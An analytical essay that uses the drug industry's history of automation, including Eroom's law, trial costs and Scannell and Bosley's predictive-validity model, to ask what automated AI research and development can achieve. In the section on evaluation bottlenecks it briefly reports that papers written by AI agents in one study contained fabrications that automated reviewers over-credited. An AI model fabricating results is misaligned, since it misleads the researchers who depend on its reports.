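# What drug discovery's automation record implies for automated AI research

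## How drugs are developed and how AI models are improved

Drug discovery is the search for molecules that can treat a disease. Drug development is the testing that follows, first in the laboratory and then in people, until a regulator allows a company to sell the drug. From the 1980s on, pharmaceutical companies automated much of the early search, using robots to test compounds and new chemical methods to make them in large numbers. The cost of each new drug still kept rising. According to *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016), it grew nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, after adjusting for inflation.

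AI companies are now automating research of their own. Their AI systems write code, analyse papers and generate training data, and many researchers expect later systems to do every part of the work, from choosing the question to finishing the model. This is usually called AI research and development (R&D) automation. Will it meet limits like the drug industry's in running experiments, judging results, or relying on tests that fail to predict what matters? The comparison is tempting because both fields put many candidates through a series of tests and keep the few that pass.

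### From target to approved drug

A project usually starts with a target, which is the molecule in the body (most often a protein) that the drug should act on. *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* (Vost, Ziv and Deane, 2025) describes a sequence in which researchers choose a target because genetic or biochemical evidence ties it to the disease. They then try to confirm that altering its activity would help a patient, a step called validation. No drug exists yet, so they are testing a theory of the disease. A wrong theory can survive for years, because nobody knows for certain whether it is right until patients take the drug.

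Researchers next look for compounds that act on the target. In high-throughput screening, robots test very large collections of compounds against it, commonly using purified protein outside any living thing, and record the "hits" that bind to it or change its activity. A hit is rarely fit to be a medicine, because it may bind weakly, bind to other proteins as well, or fail to dissolve. So chemists design a variant, make it, test it, analyse the data and design another, repeating the cycle to get stronger and more selective binding. They also want the right "ADME", which is how the body absorbs, distributes, metabolises and excretes a compound, because even a molecule that binds its target perfectly won't work as a pill if stomach acid destroys it.

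Researchers then test the best compounds in cells and animals to learn how a living body handles each drug and at what dose it does harm. These preclinical studies are usually not very large, according to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*, but they must provide detailed information on dosing and toxicity. In the United States, the company then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug in people. It submits the animal data, manufacturing details and a plan for the trials, and the FDA has 30 days to respond.

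The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives the typical size of each of the three phases of human trials. Phase I enrolls 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and mainly tests safety, including how much of the drug the body tolerates and with what side effects. Phase II enrolls up to several hundred people with the disease and tests for first signs of benefit, though the FDA warns that trials of this size cannot establish a benefit. Phase III enrolls 300 to 3,000 patients, lasts one to four years, and shows whether the drug helps. It can also reveal rarer side effects that smaller trials miss. A company needs adequate data from two large controlled trials before it applies to sell the drug.

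Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, a study for the US health department, estimate that drug development takes an average of 31 months before human trials, 28 for Phase I, 34 for Phase II, 38 for Phase III and 16 for the FDA's review. Done one after another, these stages would take a little over twelve years. Companies often start a phase before the previous one has finished, and with the overlaps that Sertkaya and Berger assume, the total is roughly ten years.

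Most candidates never get that far. Sertkaya and Berger estimate the chance of passing each of the five stages, and because a drug must pass all of them, the chances multiply:

0.68 × 0.602 × 0.359 × 0.655 × 0.883 = 0.085

Eight or nine of every hundred candidates that enter laboratory development reach the market. Of those that enter Phase I, about one in eight do, close to the 12 percent in the Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry*. The FDA's guide gives 25 to 30 percent as the share of drugs that move on from Phase III, less than half of Sertkaya and Berger's figure. The two sources roughly agree that about one drug in three gets through Phase II.

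### From idea to released model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts as it processes a large amount of text, in a process called training. An improvement is a change to the model's design, data or training procedure that produces a better model, or an equally good one with less computing.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how a company tests such changes. It covers SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are much larger, but their developers probably work in much the same order.

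Improving an AI model starts with an idea, such as a different mix of training text. Ideas that sound right often fail. For instance, scientific papers should be excellent training material, but they can make a small model worse. So a person or an AI system writes the code for the change and tests it in a small training run. In Hugging Face's standard test, engineers changed one thing and trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens (fragments of words). This took a day and a half on eight graphics processors, or GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

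They then compared the result with an unchanged model, mainly by benchmark scores, which are the share of correct answers on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as school science and common sense. To save time, they used only 1,000 questions from most sets. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, is quicker to check but can mislead. Wikipedia is easier to predict than ordinary web pages, so a model trained on it has a lower loss without being more capable.

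Larger runs more closely resemble the final training run. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face also trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, under 1 percent of the 11 trillion in the final run. Even that costs too much for a very big model, so the developers of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, tried some of their changes on a model with 3 billion. Such a run is a proxy test, a cheaper test that stands in for the outcome that matters. Hugging Face confidently drops changes that hurt a small model, but wants a longer run before trusting those that help.

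Changes that pass join the baseline, and later changes have to beat the new baseline. The developer then combines all the accepted changes in one full training run, which for SmolLM3 used 384 GPUs for 30 days. After further training to make the model useful in conversation, the developer releases it to the public. Hugging Face ran over a hundred tests while developing SmolLM3. Tests and debugging took 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. Part of the testing and debugging time went to a fault that appeared only at scale and forced a restart after a trillion tokens.

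An AI agent can now carry out the early part of this loop by itself. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent spent about ten weeks testing design changes to image-recognition models. It submitted roughly 150 jobs, kept the changes that worked and reverted the others. Half of its substantive runs finished within about two and a half hours, and the longest lasted six days.

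The two paths line up roughly as follows.

| Drug | Tested on | AI model | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Genetic and biochemical evidence | Idea | Earlier results, reasoning |
| Find hits | The target, often as isolated protein | Code | Software checks |
| Improve the hits | Laboratory assays | Small training run | Small model, about a day |
| Preclinical tests | Cells and animals | Larger run | Bigger model, part of the data |
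| Phases I and II | On average 51, then 235 people | Benchmark scores | Fixed sets of questions |
| Phase III | On average 630 patients | Full training run | Final model, weeks or months |
| Approval | The regulator's review | Release | The public |

The match is loose, and the lower rows leave out a difference in how candidates are tested. A drug goes through human trials on its own, so a Phase III result is evidence about that one molecule. A change to an AI model goes into the full training run along with many others, so the finished model gives little information about any one of them.

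Drug companies and AI companies also spend their money at different stages of development. Sertkaya and Berger estimate that clinical trials account for about 68 percent of a drug's out-of-pocket cost, or 53 percent after counting failures and the cost of capital. In AI, most of the spending comes before the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at the smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Neither pair of researchers compares the two industries, but their figures together suggest that making early search cheaper would affect a modest share of a drug company's budget and a large share of an AI company's.

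### Faster steps, faster processes and output per dollar

People often mix up three quantities when they argue about automation. Step speed is how quickly one stage handles its candidates. Process speed is how quickly an idea gets from target to approved drug, or from proposal to released model. Output per dollar is the number of useful results divided by total spending, including spending on failures.

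Clinical trials can take far more time and money than screening compounds. Suppose a hypothetical drug company spends a year and $10 million screening 10,000 compounds, then puts ten candidates through eight years of trials at $50 million each. If one succeeds, the company has spent nine years and $510 million to develop one drug.

The company now buys robots that screen the same 10,000 compounds in a month for the same $10 million. The robots test compounds on isolated protein instead of living tissue, and one in fifteen of the candidates they find succeeds, compared with one in ten before. The company therefore has to put fifteen candidates through trials to get its drug, which brings the total cost to $760 million.

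Screening is now twelve times faster, but the whole process is only about 11 percent faster because the trials still take eight years. Output per dollar has fallen by a third. This could happen without anyone at the company making a foolish decision, and the head of screening could truthfully report a success.

Output is also hard to measure. The Congressional Budget Office points out that approvals often come a decade or more after the spending that produced them, and that a simple count ignores how much better each drug is than existing treatments. AI research has no approvals to count, so a common substitute is the computing power a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that this requirement has been halving about every six months. That figure describes the pace of progress but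 not output per dollar, because the number of researchers and the computing power available to them grew over the same years.

### Three kinds of bottleneck

The economist Benjamin Jones analyzes AI's effect on research in terms of "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more research gets done when more thinking becomes available, and which other inputs then run short. In developing drugs and improving AI models, these scarce inputs fall into three groups.

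An experiment bottleneck arises when the necessary tests are slow or expensive to run. In medicine, a Phase III trial has to enrol hundreds of patients and wait to see what happens to them, and faster screening robots don't shorten the wait. In AI research, the delay comes from training runs. According to *AIRA_2* (2026), an agent that waits for each result can try only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on tasks that need heavy computing. Running experiments in parallel eases this bottleneck if there are enough chips.

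Extra computing power helps only where computing power is lacking. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), researchers had OpenAI's Codex agent repeat eight projects on faster GPUs with a matching budget. The average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the researchers concluded that the agent's weakness was in designing experiments.

An evaluation bottleneck arises when people cannot judge results as fast as others produce them. The FDA's review of a finished drug application is one example. The main trials are over by then, but specialists in medicine, statistics, chemistry and other fields still have to work through the data. The 16-month average includes the time companies take to answer questions. In AI, the *Auto-Research* study's own methods provide an example. Its automated reviewers gave papers written by AI agents more credit than human reviewers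 did, and some of those papers contained fabrications. Agents can write papers far faster than people can read them, so if automated reviewers are too generous, progress is limited by how fast people can read the papers carefully.

A validity bottleneck arises when test results poorly predict the outcome that matters. Every drug that enters Phase II has already done well in the laboratory and in animals. Yet in a 2019 study that Vost and colleagues cite, lack of efficacy was the main reason for over half of Phase II failures and over 60 percent of Phase III failures.

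The AI counterpart is a small training run that gives a misleading result. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) describes the standard practice of comparing data mixtures on small models. It reports that slight changes to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, could produce inconsistent findings. A team's choice of data could then depend on an unrelated setting. Using a very low learning rate in the small runs was a fairly simple remedy, so better test design can sometimes remove a validity problem.

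Validity is the hardest of the three to notice. Everyone can see a queue for GPUs or a pile of unread results, but a weak test still produces results on time. Scannell and Bosley, who express a test's predictive validity as a correlation, add that drug companies check nearly every test against the next one in line and seldom against the final outcome. An early test can therefore look excellent because it agrees with a later test that predicts patients' responses just as poorly.

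### Three views

Opinions differ on which of these limits will constrain AI research, and how tightly. One view is that faster search cannot make up for weak tests. Scannell and Bosley argue this for drugs and think their model fits many searches for rare successes, but applying it to AI research is an inference from their work. Another view, which Forethought develops, is that AI research will escape the drug industry's pattern because better AI makes better AI researchers, and this loop could accelerate even on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion. A third view is that compute and waiting time will cap the speedup, the number of times faster that progress runs with automation than without it. In one economic model that *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent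 researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold.

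## Which parts of drug discovery sped up and which did not

Nearly all the steps that sped up in drug discovery come before human trials. Laboratories learned to make and test molecules many times faster. Human trials, which take most of the money and time, became longer and more expensive, and drug candidates became no more likely to pass them.

### Making and testing molecules

Chemists once made compounds one at a time. Combinatorial chemistry produces many compounds per reaction. In one common version, a chemist divides a large batch of tiny plastic beads among 20 vessels and attaches a different chemical building block in each. The chemist then mixes the beads, divides them among 20 vessels again, attaches a second block, and repeats the procedure for a third. After these 60 reactions, the beads carry 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 different compounds. Making them separately, at three reactions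 each, would take 24,000 reactions.

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues reviewed what such methods had achieved, in a paper that Scannell and Bosley quote at length. The 2012 group estimated that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s.

Robots screened the new compounds. A robot puts a different compound in each of the hundreds or thousands of tiny wells on a plastic plate, then adds the target protein and a chemical that glows when the protein is active. A detector measures the light from every well, and software lists the dim ones, where the compound may have blocked the protein. The wells need very little protein, and the machines can run all night. Between the mid-1990s and 2012, the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein fell about tenfold.

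Finding and understanding targets became easier too. DNA sequencing, which helps researchers find genes with a role in disease, became over a billion times faster after the 1970s. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of a protein and calculate the protein's shape from how the crystal scatters X-rays. By 2012 the calculation took at least a thousand times fewer working hours than it had fifty years earlier, and chemists could use the shape to design molecules that fit the protein.

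Thibault Géoui, who was a doctoral student in structural biology from 2003 to 2006, told Drug Target Review that he used to grow crystals by mixing one-microlitre drops by hand and covering each well with a fragile glass slide. The robots that took over could do a thousand times as many experiments with a hundredth of the material, without breaking the slides. He concluded that speeding up one step without looking at the whole process "creates bottlenecks somewhere else".

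These figures describe single steps, not output per dollar, and having 800 times as many compounds does not mean having 800 times as many useful ones. Scannell and Bosley cite evidence that managers who judged research by the quantity of activity rather than the quality of decisions sometimes made matters worse. In AI research, the nearest equivalent to quantity of activity is probably the number of experiments an agent runs in a day, though this comparison is an inference that Scannell and Bosley don't make.

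### Human trials

If the new tools had produced much better candidates, more of them should have passed human trials. Scannell and Bosley report that drugs are more likely to fail in trials now than in the 1970s, while Scannell's 2012 paper described the success rate of small-molecule drugs as roughly constant over fifty years. The two accounts conflict, but neither is consistent with a large improvement. Also, if about one drug in eight that enters Phase I reaches the market, even perfect selection of candidates could raise the yield only eightfold, which is tiny compared with the gains in sequencing or chemistry.

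Some kinds of drug succeed more often than the average. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by an investor in young biotechnology companies, reports that biologics (large molecules, such as antibodies, that living cells make) succeed about twice as often as small-molecule drugs. Drugs supported by human genetic evidence are two to three times as likely to succeed as those without it.

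Trials have not become quicker. The time needed to take a new drug to market has barely changed in two decades, according to *Some Aspects and Convergence of Human and Veterinary Drug Repositioning*. The time from the start of Phase I to the application for approval rose from about 93 months in 2020 to 100 months in 2024, according to Deloitte figures in BioSpace's *Pharma R&D Returns Grow Again, But Deloitte Warns Progress is ‘Fragile’*.

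The trend continued in 2025. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that trials lengthened overall and that the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months. Cancer trials enrolled patients faster, but they made up more of the total, which cancelled the gain. No patients are treated during the gaps, so some of the time in drug development evidently goes on planning, paperwork and waiting for decisions. Companies could in principle shorten that time without any advance in biology.

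The COVID-19 pandemic provided some evidence that they can. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, a retrospective on the firm's annual studies of drug research, reports that average development times fell in 2021, when regulators were flexible, companies agreed trial plans with them in advance and money was plentiful. The urgency then faded. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) describes a voucher scheme that aims to cut the agency's reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. Even if it works, it would save less than a year of a process that lasts ten years or more, and it was first used to relaunch an old antibiotic.

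Sertkaya and Berger estimate that trials account for about 68 percent of out-of-pocket cost and, if the stages run one after another, about 68 percent of development time. The Century of Biology reports that laboratory and animal work on one drug costs about $11.8 million, or 7 percent of the total, while a Phase III trial costs about $90 million and studies after approval cost about $40 million.

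Those numbers understate early research's share of the cost because they follow a single drug that succeeds, and most drugs fail. With the success rates given earlier, a company has to start about twelve candidates in the laboratory and put fewer than two through Phase III to get one approval. That comes to roughly $140 million of laboratory work and $155 million of Phase III trials per approved drug. (This is a calculation from the two sources' figures; neither makes it.) *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* attributes about three quarters of the cost of a new drug to failures. So cheaper laboratory work would save a useful amount, but a company would save more by dropping candidates that will fail before they reach patients.

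How much laboratory costs matter also depends on who is paying. About two thirds of applications to start Phase I trials come from small companies, which often sell a promising drug to a large company after Phase II. According to The Century of Biology, laboratory work is about 30 percent of their spending up to that point. Large companies are limited more by the cost of trials. Ben Liu, who runs the drug developer Formation Bio, recalls pitching an exciting academic molecule to a large company and being told that it already had more good drugs than it could afford to take through trials.

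The price of running a trial has also risen steeply. George Yancopoulos, co-founder of the drug company Regeneron, has said that a trial cost $10,000 per patient when the company started in 1988 and can now cost as much as $500,000. Deloitte's estimate of the average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch, including failures, rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. Deloitte attributes the rise mainly to more complicated trials and patients who are harder to recruit, and only secondarily to inflation. But US consumer prices rose by nearly half over those years, so inflation probably accounts for a good part of the increase.

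### Eroom's law

Scannell and his colleagues gave the long-run trend its name in 2012. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards. Eroom's law is the observation that new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of R&D halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. Sixty years contain 60 ÷ 9, or about 6.7, halvings, and

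2^(60/9) ≈ 100

Research spending produced about a hundred times as many new drugs per dollar in 1950 as in 2010. That is a decline of a little over 7 percent a year, which a research director could easily mistake for a run of disappointing years.

Almost all of the change came from spending. Munos (2009) examined the roughly 1,200 new drugs the FDA had approved since 1950, about 20 a year, and found that drug companies' output had been essentially constant. Scannell's OECD essay, *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, gives a range of 20 to 30 approvals a year until about 2010. Approvals were sometimes higher, averaging 37.2 a year in 1995–1999 before dropping to 22.6 in 2005–2009, according to *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy*.

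If approvals stayed level while approvals per dollar fell a hundredfold, real spending must have grown about a hundredfold, or about 8 percent a year for sixty years. Munos took the steady number of approvals to mean that the industry was not in a slump, and that its way of doing research might only be able to produce about 20 drugs a year.

The decline was already thirty years old when combinatorial chemistry and screening robots arrived, and it continued at much the same rate afterwards. This timing makes it hard to blame automation for the decline or to credit it with an improvement.

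### The rise after 2010

Approvals per dollar stopped falling around 2010 and began to rise modestly, while approvals roughly doubled. Ringel and others, including Scannell, described the change in a 2020 paper, and the OECD essay summarises it. Each new drug now had fewer eligible patients, partly because companies had turned towards rare diseases, whose causes are often easier to find through genetics.

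Drug approvals per dollar of R&D spending rose by roughly 50 percent between the late 2000s and the late 2010s. By the FDA's count, approvals averaged about 44 a year in 2016–2019, nearly twice the 2005–2009 figure. US drug companies' R&D spending grew by 25.8 percent between 2008 and 2019 after adjustment for medical prices, according to *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US, 2000-2018*. The 50 percent figure is a rough estimate from mismatched sources, and adjusting for medical prices, which tend to rise faster than others, makes the growth in spending look smaller. Even a 50 percent rise undoes only five or six years of a sixty-year decline.

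The increase also looks more like a single step up than a new trend. The FDA's drug centre approved an average of about 46 new drugs a year from 2016 to 2020 and 47 a year from 2021 to 2025. Large companies' R&D spending rose from $92 billion in 2016 to $163 billion in 2023, not adjusted for inflation (Aitken 2024, *A Decade of Drug Development*). Approvals per dollar have therefore probably fallen again since the late 2010s, at least for large companies.

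This may explain why informed people disagree about whether Eroom's law still holds. The Century of Biology says the decline has continued steadily, while the OECD essay says the trend broke around 2010. *Talking About Eroom's Law*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger tlint101, recalculates the ratio up to 2024 and finds about 0.4 drugs per billion dollars in 2012–2015, then a small rise. The trend looks like a recovery when measured from 2010, but like a decline when measured from 2018, when the FDA approved a record 59 drugs.

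In 2025 the FDA's drug centre approved 46 new drugs, half of them for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. The 2026 total should be higher. The centre had approved 24 by 7 July, compared with 19 by the middle of 2025, according to *Mid-Year Review* (Van Arnum, 2026). *FDA News Recap* (Brooks, 2026) lists 22 new therapies in the third quarter. If the two counts use the same criteria, which is not certain, approvals in 2026 had roughly matched the 2025 total by the end of September. IQVIA counted 79 new drugs launched worldwide in 2025, 30 of them only in China.

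Financial returns follow a different course. Since 2010, Deloitte has estimated the internal rate of return on large companies' late-stage drugs, covering 12 companies at first and 20 later. This is the annual interest rate at which analysts' forecast sales of those drugs would just repay the cost of developing them, including failures.

| Year | Expected return | Without GLP-1 drugs |
|---|---|---|
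| 2010 | 10.1% | |
| 2014 | 7.2% | |
| 2019 | 1.5% | |
| 2021 | 6.8% | |
| 2022 | 1.2% | |
| 2023 | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| 2024 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| 2025 | 7.0% | 2.9% |

The jump in 2021 came from COVID-19 products. The estimate fell sharply once regulators approved the most valuable of these, because approved products no longer counted as late-stage research. Deloitte calls the 2022 figure partly a statistical artefact.

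The recent recovery in returns owes much to GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* estimates that they account for 38 percent of the expected revenue from 2025's late-stage drugs. Excluding them, the return fell between 2024 and 2025. The median company's return rose only from 3.8 to 4.0 percent. In the same year, the average cost of developing a drug rose by a fifth.

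Returns can improve while research becomes less efficient if a few drugs sell extremely well, so Deloitte's series is a poor guide to whether automation has made research more productive. It is a better guide to how well investors do, though it relies on forecasts.

### Problems with the measure

Approvals per dollar is a crude ratio, and critics have good grounds for questioning both the number of approvals and the spending. Until 1962, a company in the United States had to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked. Companies seeking approval today have to supply far more evidence, and some of the extra spending has paid for that evidence, which is worth having. The OECD essay points out that an approval now is not equivalent to one in the 1960s, although many productivity measures treat them as equal.

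Drugs also differ enormously in value. Manfouo and Seifert (2025) observe in *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* that a few drugs become blockbusters and many do poorly in the market. According to Deloitte, about 9 percent of the late-stage projects of 2025 account for around 70 percent of forecast sales. Sales are an imperfect measure of the benefit to patients, but that benefit is probably just as concentrated in a few drugs. A year with one great drug and 20 mediocre ones could easily do more good than a year with 50 mediocre ones, but counting drugs would rank the second year higher.

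The usual count of approvals leaves out some of the most valuable products, including the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, because it covers only the FDA's drug centre. That centre made 46 approvals in 2025. A separate centre handles vaccines and gene therapies, and adding its approvals brings the total to 58.

Spending is no easier to measure than output. Industry accounts omit public research. Cleary, Jackson and Ledley (2021) traced $187 billion of funding from the US National Institutes of Health to research connected with drugs approved between 2010 and 2019, and found that the funding had contributed to every one of them. Industry spending can also rise faster than research effort. A company that pays fifty times as much per patient as in 1988 is not making fifty times the effort. Part of that increase is general inflation, which the spending figures in Eroom's law are adjusted for,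 but wages and hospital fees can rise faster than other prices, and a general price index doesn't correct for that.

Estimates of the cost of a single drug run from $161 million to $4.54 billion, according to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*. The cost of capital, meaning what investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, makes up 33 to 51 percent of the estimated total. Eroom's law leaves out the cost of capital because it divides approvals by what companies actually spent.

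Estimates of R&D spending per drug also depend on whose spending an analyst counts. *Analysis of pharma R&D productivity* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2023) followed 16 of the largest companies from 2001 to 2020 and found that they spent $6.16 billion on R&D per new drug. Splitting the period in half gives about $7.0 billion per drug in the first decade and $5.7 billion in the second, not adjusted for inflation. This apparent improvement is hard to interpret because the companies had licensed or bought 113 of their 251 new drugs from others before approval, and their R&D figures would miss much of what the original owners had paid to discover those drugs. The companies' share of all FDA approvals also fell from 76 to 25 percent over the same years, so their results became less representative of the industry.

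The delay between spending and approval, which the Congressional Budget Office raises as a difficulty, matters less for the long trend than it seems. If spending grows by 8 percent a year and approvals depend on spending five years earlier, matching each year's approvals to that earlier spending multiplies every point on the graph by about 1.5. The slope and the hundredfold fall stay the same. The lag can mislead when spending growth changes suddenly, so it is a bigger concern for the years since 2010 than for the sixty years before.

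Nobody can say exactly how much of the fall would remain after the other corrections. But even on the generous assumptions that an approval today represents five times as much useful evidence as one in 1950, and that the things researchers buy have become twice as expensive relative to everything else, output per dollar would still have fallen tenfold, halving about every 18 years. Better drugs alone would erase the fall only if the average drug approved in 2010 were worth roughly a hundred times the average drug of 1950. The OECD essay puts the "golden age" of medicines between about 1940 and 1970 and describes most new drugs as offering marginal clinical gains, so correcting for value may well make the decline look worse.

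The new tools may have helped despite the fall. Companies were turning to harder diseases and competing against better and cheaper old drugs, and the cost of a new medicine might have risen even more without the robots. But the tools plainly did not lower the cost of the whole process, and that conclusion doesn't depend on any price index. The 800-fold gain in chemists' output was complete in the 1990s, and molecules from that decade should have reached the market ten or more years later. In 2005–2009 the FDA approved an average of 22.6 new drugs a year, barely above the average since 1950.

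## The view that faster search cannot make up for weak tests

A company that tests ten times as many compounds should find more good drugs, but how many more depends on how well its tests tell good compounds from bad ones. Scannell and Bosley modeled this mathematically and found that, over much of the range they examined, a slightly better test helps more than testing ten times as many compounds. A slightly worse test can cancel everything the company gained from faster robots. They wrote about drugs, but their argument is probably the best one for expecting automated AI research to disappoint.

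### A test score and a true value

In the model, each candidate has a true value, R, which for a drug means how much it would help patients, and a test score, Y. Scannell and Bosley measure R and Y in standard deviations from the average and assume that they follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve extended to two dimensions) with correlation ρ, which is the test's predictive validity. The test ranks candidates in exactly the right order at ρ = 1 and no better than chance at ρ = 0.

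A reliable test gives the same answer twice, and a laboratory can make a noisy test more reliable by repeating it and averaging the results. Repetition doesn't make a test valid if it measures the wrong thing.

A candidate advances if its score reaches a threshold, y_t, and it counts as good if its true value reaches another threshold, r_t. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of advancing candidates that turn out to be good, is

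PPV = P(Y ≥ y_t and R ≥ r_t) ÷ P(Y ≥ y_t)

The threshold y_t also represents throughput, because faster testing lets a company be more selective. If the next stage has room for 100 candidates, a company that tests 100,000 can take the top 1 in 1,000, those scoring at least 3.09 standard deviations above the average. If it tests a million, it can take the top 1 in 10,000, and the threshold rises to 3.72.

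Now suppose that 1 candidate in 100 is good, which puts r_t at 2.33, and that the test has ρ = 0.5. Among candidates with a given score y, the true values follow a normal distribution with mean ρy and variance 1 − ρ². The chance that one of them is good is therefore

P(good, given y) = Φ((ρy − r_t) ÷ √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. A candidate that only just passes, with a score of 3.09, has an 18 percent chance of being good. One that scores 4 has a 35 percent chance. The average over everything above the threshold is about 23 percent.

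So the company gets about 23 good candidates in its 100 places, compared with one if it had picked at random. If it buys faster robots and tests a million compounds, it gets about 35. If it instead improves the test, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6, it also gets about 35, without testing more compounds. But if the new robots work only with a cruder test, so that ρ drops to 0.4, the company gets about 21, fewer than before.

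This table gives the percentage of good candidates among those that advance, again with 1 in 100 good at the start.

| ρ | Top 1 in 100 advance | Top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 9% | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 23% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 19% | 35% | 52% |

With a very weak test, a hundredfold increase in throughput adds less than one good candidate per hundred. If a company selects the top 1 in 1,000 candidates using a test with a correlation of ρ = 0.5, a fall in ρ to about 0.42 would cancel a tenfold gain in throughput, and a fall to about 0.37 would cancel a hundredfold gain. A company could easily miss a change of that size. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues pointed out in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (2022) that researchers would need samples in the hundreds to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence. Yet in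 their financial model of a large drug company, that difference could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each candidate that enters Phase I.

Throughput still matters. Scannell and Bosley found that it has a large effect when ρ is already high and good candidates are very rare, such as 1 in 100,000. The best result in the table comes from combining high throughput with high ρ, and Scannell makes the same point in Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. The problem is gaining speed by giving up validity, as the hypothetical company did when its new robots tested compounds on isolated protein instead of living tissue.

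### Several tests in a row

Real candidates face a series of tests. Scannell and Bosley describe the series by its effect on the ratio of good candidates to bad ones. Let A be the number of good candidates at the start and U the number of bad ones. Each test has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of good candidates that it passes, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of bad candidates that it passes. After two tests, the ratio is

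(A ÷ U) × (TPR₁ ÷ FPR₁) × (TPR₂ ÷ FPR₂)

and each further test multiplies it again. In the worked example, the test passes about 23 of every 1,000 good candidates and about 8 of every 10,000 bad ones. Dividing the first rate by the second gives roughly 30, so a starting ratio of 1 to 99 becomes about 30 to 99, or 23 to 77. The test throws away nearly all the good candidates, which a company can afford only if candidates are cheap and plentiful.

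A later test's rates must be measured among the candidates that reach it. If the second test makes the same mistakes as the first, it passes good and bad survivors at similar rates, so its ratio is close to one. Four stages that look rigorous may therefore filter candidates little better than one.

Scannell and Bosley compared chains of tests of different lengths, counting the top tenth of candidates as good and letting the top tenth of scores pass each test. With a single test whose scores have a correlation (ρ) of 0.9 with the true value, a company has to screen 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With two tests at 0.7 it has to screen 33, and with three at 0.6 it has to screen 70. The single test also leaves a higher share of good candidates among those that pass. Four tests at 0.9 require 22 candidates per success, and 91 percent of those that pass are good. Four tests at 0.3 require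 about 739, and slightly more of those that pass are bad than good. For simplicity, Scannell and Bosley assume that the tests in a chain correlate with each other as strongly as they do with the true value.

An extra test can even make selection worse if it agrees closely with the first test but poorly with the true value, because it then selects for the first test's errors. Tests that fail for different reasons are much more useful together, which is why chemists combine measures of toxicity, absorption and efficacy. The drawback is that few candidates do well on all of them, so the company has to screen more. Scannell jokingly calls this tendency to fail for different reasons "uncorrelated wrongness". He told Decoding Bio that he saw it in 12 studies of one class of compounds in macaques, rats, mice and pigs. He has a stake in the idea because he now runs a company that is developing those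 compounds.

A better early test also makes the later ones look better. Suppose the next stage is a trial that passes 90 percent of good drugs and 20 percent of bad ones. If 23 of the 100 drugs that enter are good, the share that passes is

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

If 35 of every 100 drugs entering the trial are good, the pass rate is 0.445. More drugs pass even though the trial is unchanged. According to Scannell, the financial models that drug companies use treat the pass rates of successive stages as independent, so they cannot show how much a better early test is worth. A manager will therefore have trouble justifying spending on one.

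### Evidence from drug discovery

In a talk with the same title as the 2022 paper, *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell describes his favourite example, antibiotics. In 1932 Gerhard Domagk, at the German company Bayer, had a couple of hundred compounds to test and found Prontosil, perhaps the most broadly useful antibacterial drug until penicillin. Between 1995 and 2005, several companies used newly sequenced bacterial genomes to choose about 70 targets and ran well over 100 screening campaigns against them, many with more than half a million compounds, but found nothing worth taking into trials.

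Domagk's generation tested compounds in living animals, while the later campaigns tested them against single bacterial proteins. Scannell and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the later tests' lower validity. The comparison is imperfect because Domagk had far fewer existing drugs to beat. But the later campaigns had tens of thousands of times as many compounds, which should have improved their results at least somewhat.

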